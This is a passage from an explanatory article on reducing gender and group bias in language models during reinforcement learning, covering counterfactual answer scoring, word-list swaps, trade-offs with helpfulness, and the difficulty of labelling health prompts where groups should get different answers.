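Suppose the man's answers average 5.3 under his prompt and the woman's average 5.0 under hers. The gap of 0.3 might mean that he gets better answers, or that the reward model scores everything higher when the prompt mentions a man. Scoring his reworded answers under her prompt shows which explanation is right. If they also average 5.0, the extra 0.3 came from the prompt, and her answers need no correction. If they average 4.6, the model writes different answers for the two people, and the reward model gives higher scores to the ones that fit the group.

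The second step makes the same edit as CDA and has the usual weaknesses of a word list, although the program leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged. Demir and colleagues considered using a language model instead, but kept the word list because the program has to run on every answer during training and a language model might introduce its own biases.

#### What it gained

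The method made answers to the two members of a pair more alike in substance and tone than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. It scored highest on open-ended answers among the four methods the team tried. Three language models did the scoring, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair.

Open-ended answers need their own test, as results from a rival method show. The method trains the model to give each next word the same probability under both prompts, and it did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. But a model trained this way described an ordinary management job when asked about the role of a "male change management executive", and a job centred on gender inclusion when asked about a female one. The two answers began alike but diverged because small differences between words add up over a long text.

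Every method slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none stopped it. Even with the best method, the gap on yes-or-no decisions ended far above where it began. A stronger correction narrowed that gap further but made the answers less helpful and lowered other fairness scores. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) describes a similar conflict outside medicine, where rewriting climate change messages to narrow one measure of disparity widened another.

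#### Pairs that should get different answers

In another experiment, the team also trained on dependent pairs but applied the correction only to invariant pairs. Garg and colleagues had tried a similar exemption for toxic comments, without success.

Here the exemption partly worked. Answers to dependent prompts stayed about as good as at the start, while ordinary reinforcement learning made them worse. But on Wang and colleagues' questions where two groups should get different answers, the corrected model was right less often than the ordinary one. The gap on yes-or-no decisions also grew as large as it did without correction. Even with the pairs sorted in advance, some of the pressure towards equal answers seems to have spread to questions where the answers should differ.

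This is only indirect evidence for medicine. Qwen3-4B is a small general model, not a clinical one, and although many of the prompts were about health, the team didn't test it on patient notes, diagnoses or triage. Sorting the pairs would also be harder in clinical text. Only 87 of the 1,144 HealthBench pairs are labelled dependent, and GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels without a clinician checking each one. If a question about creatinine were mislabelled as invariant, training would push the model towards giving both sexes the same answer.
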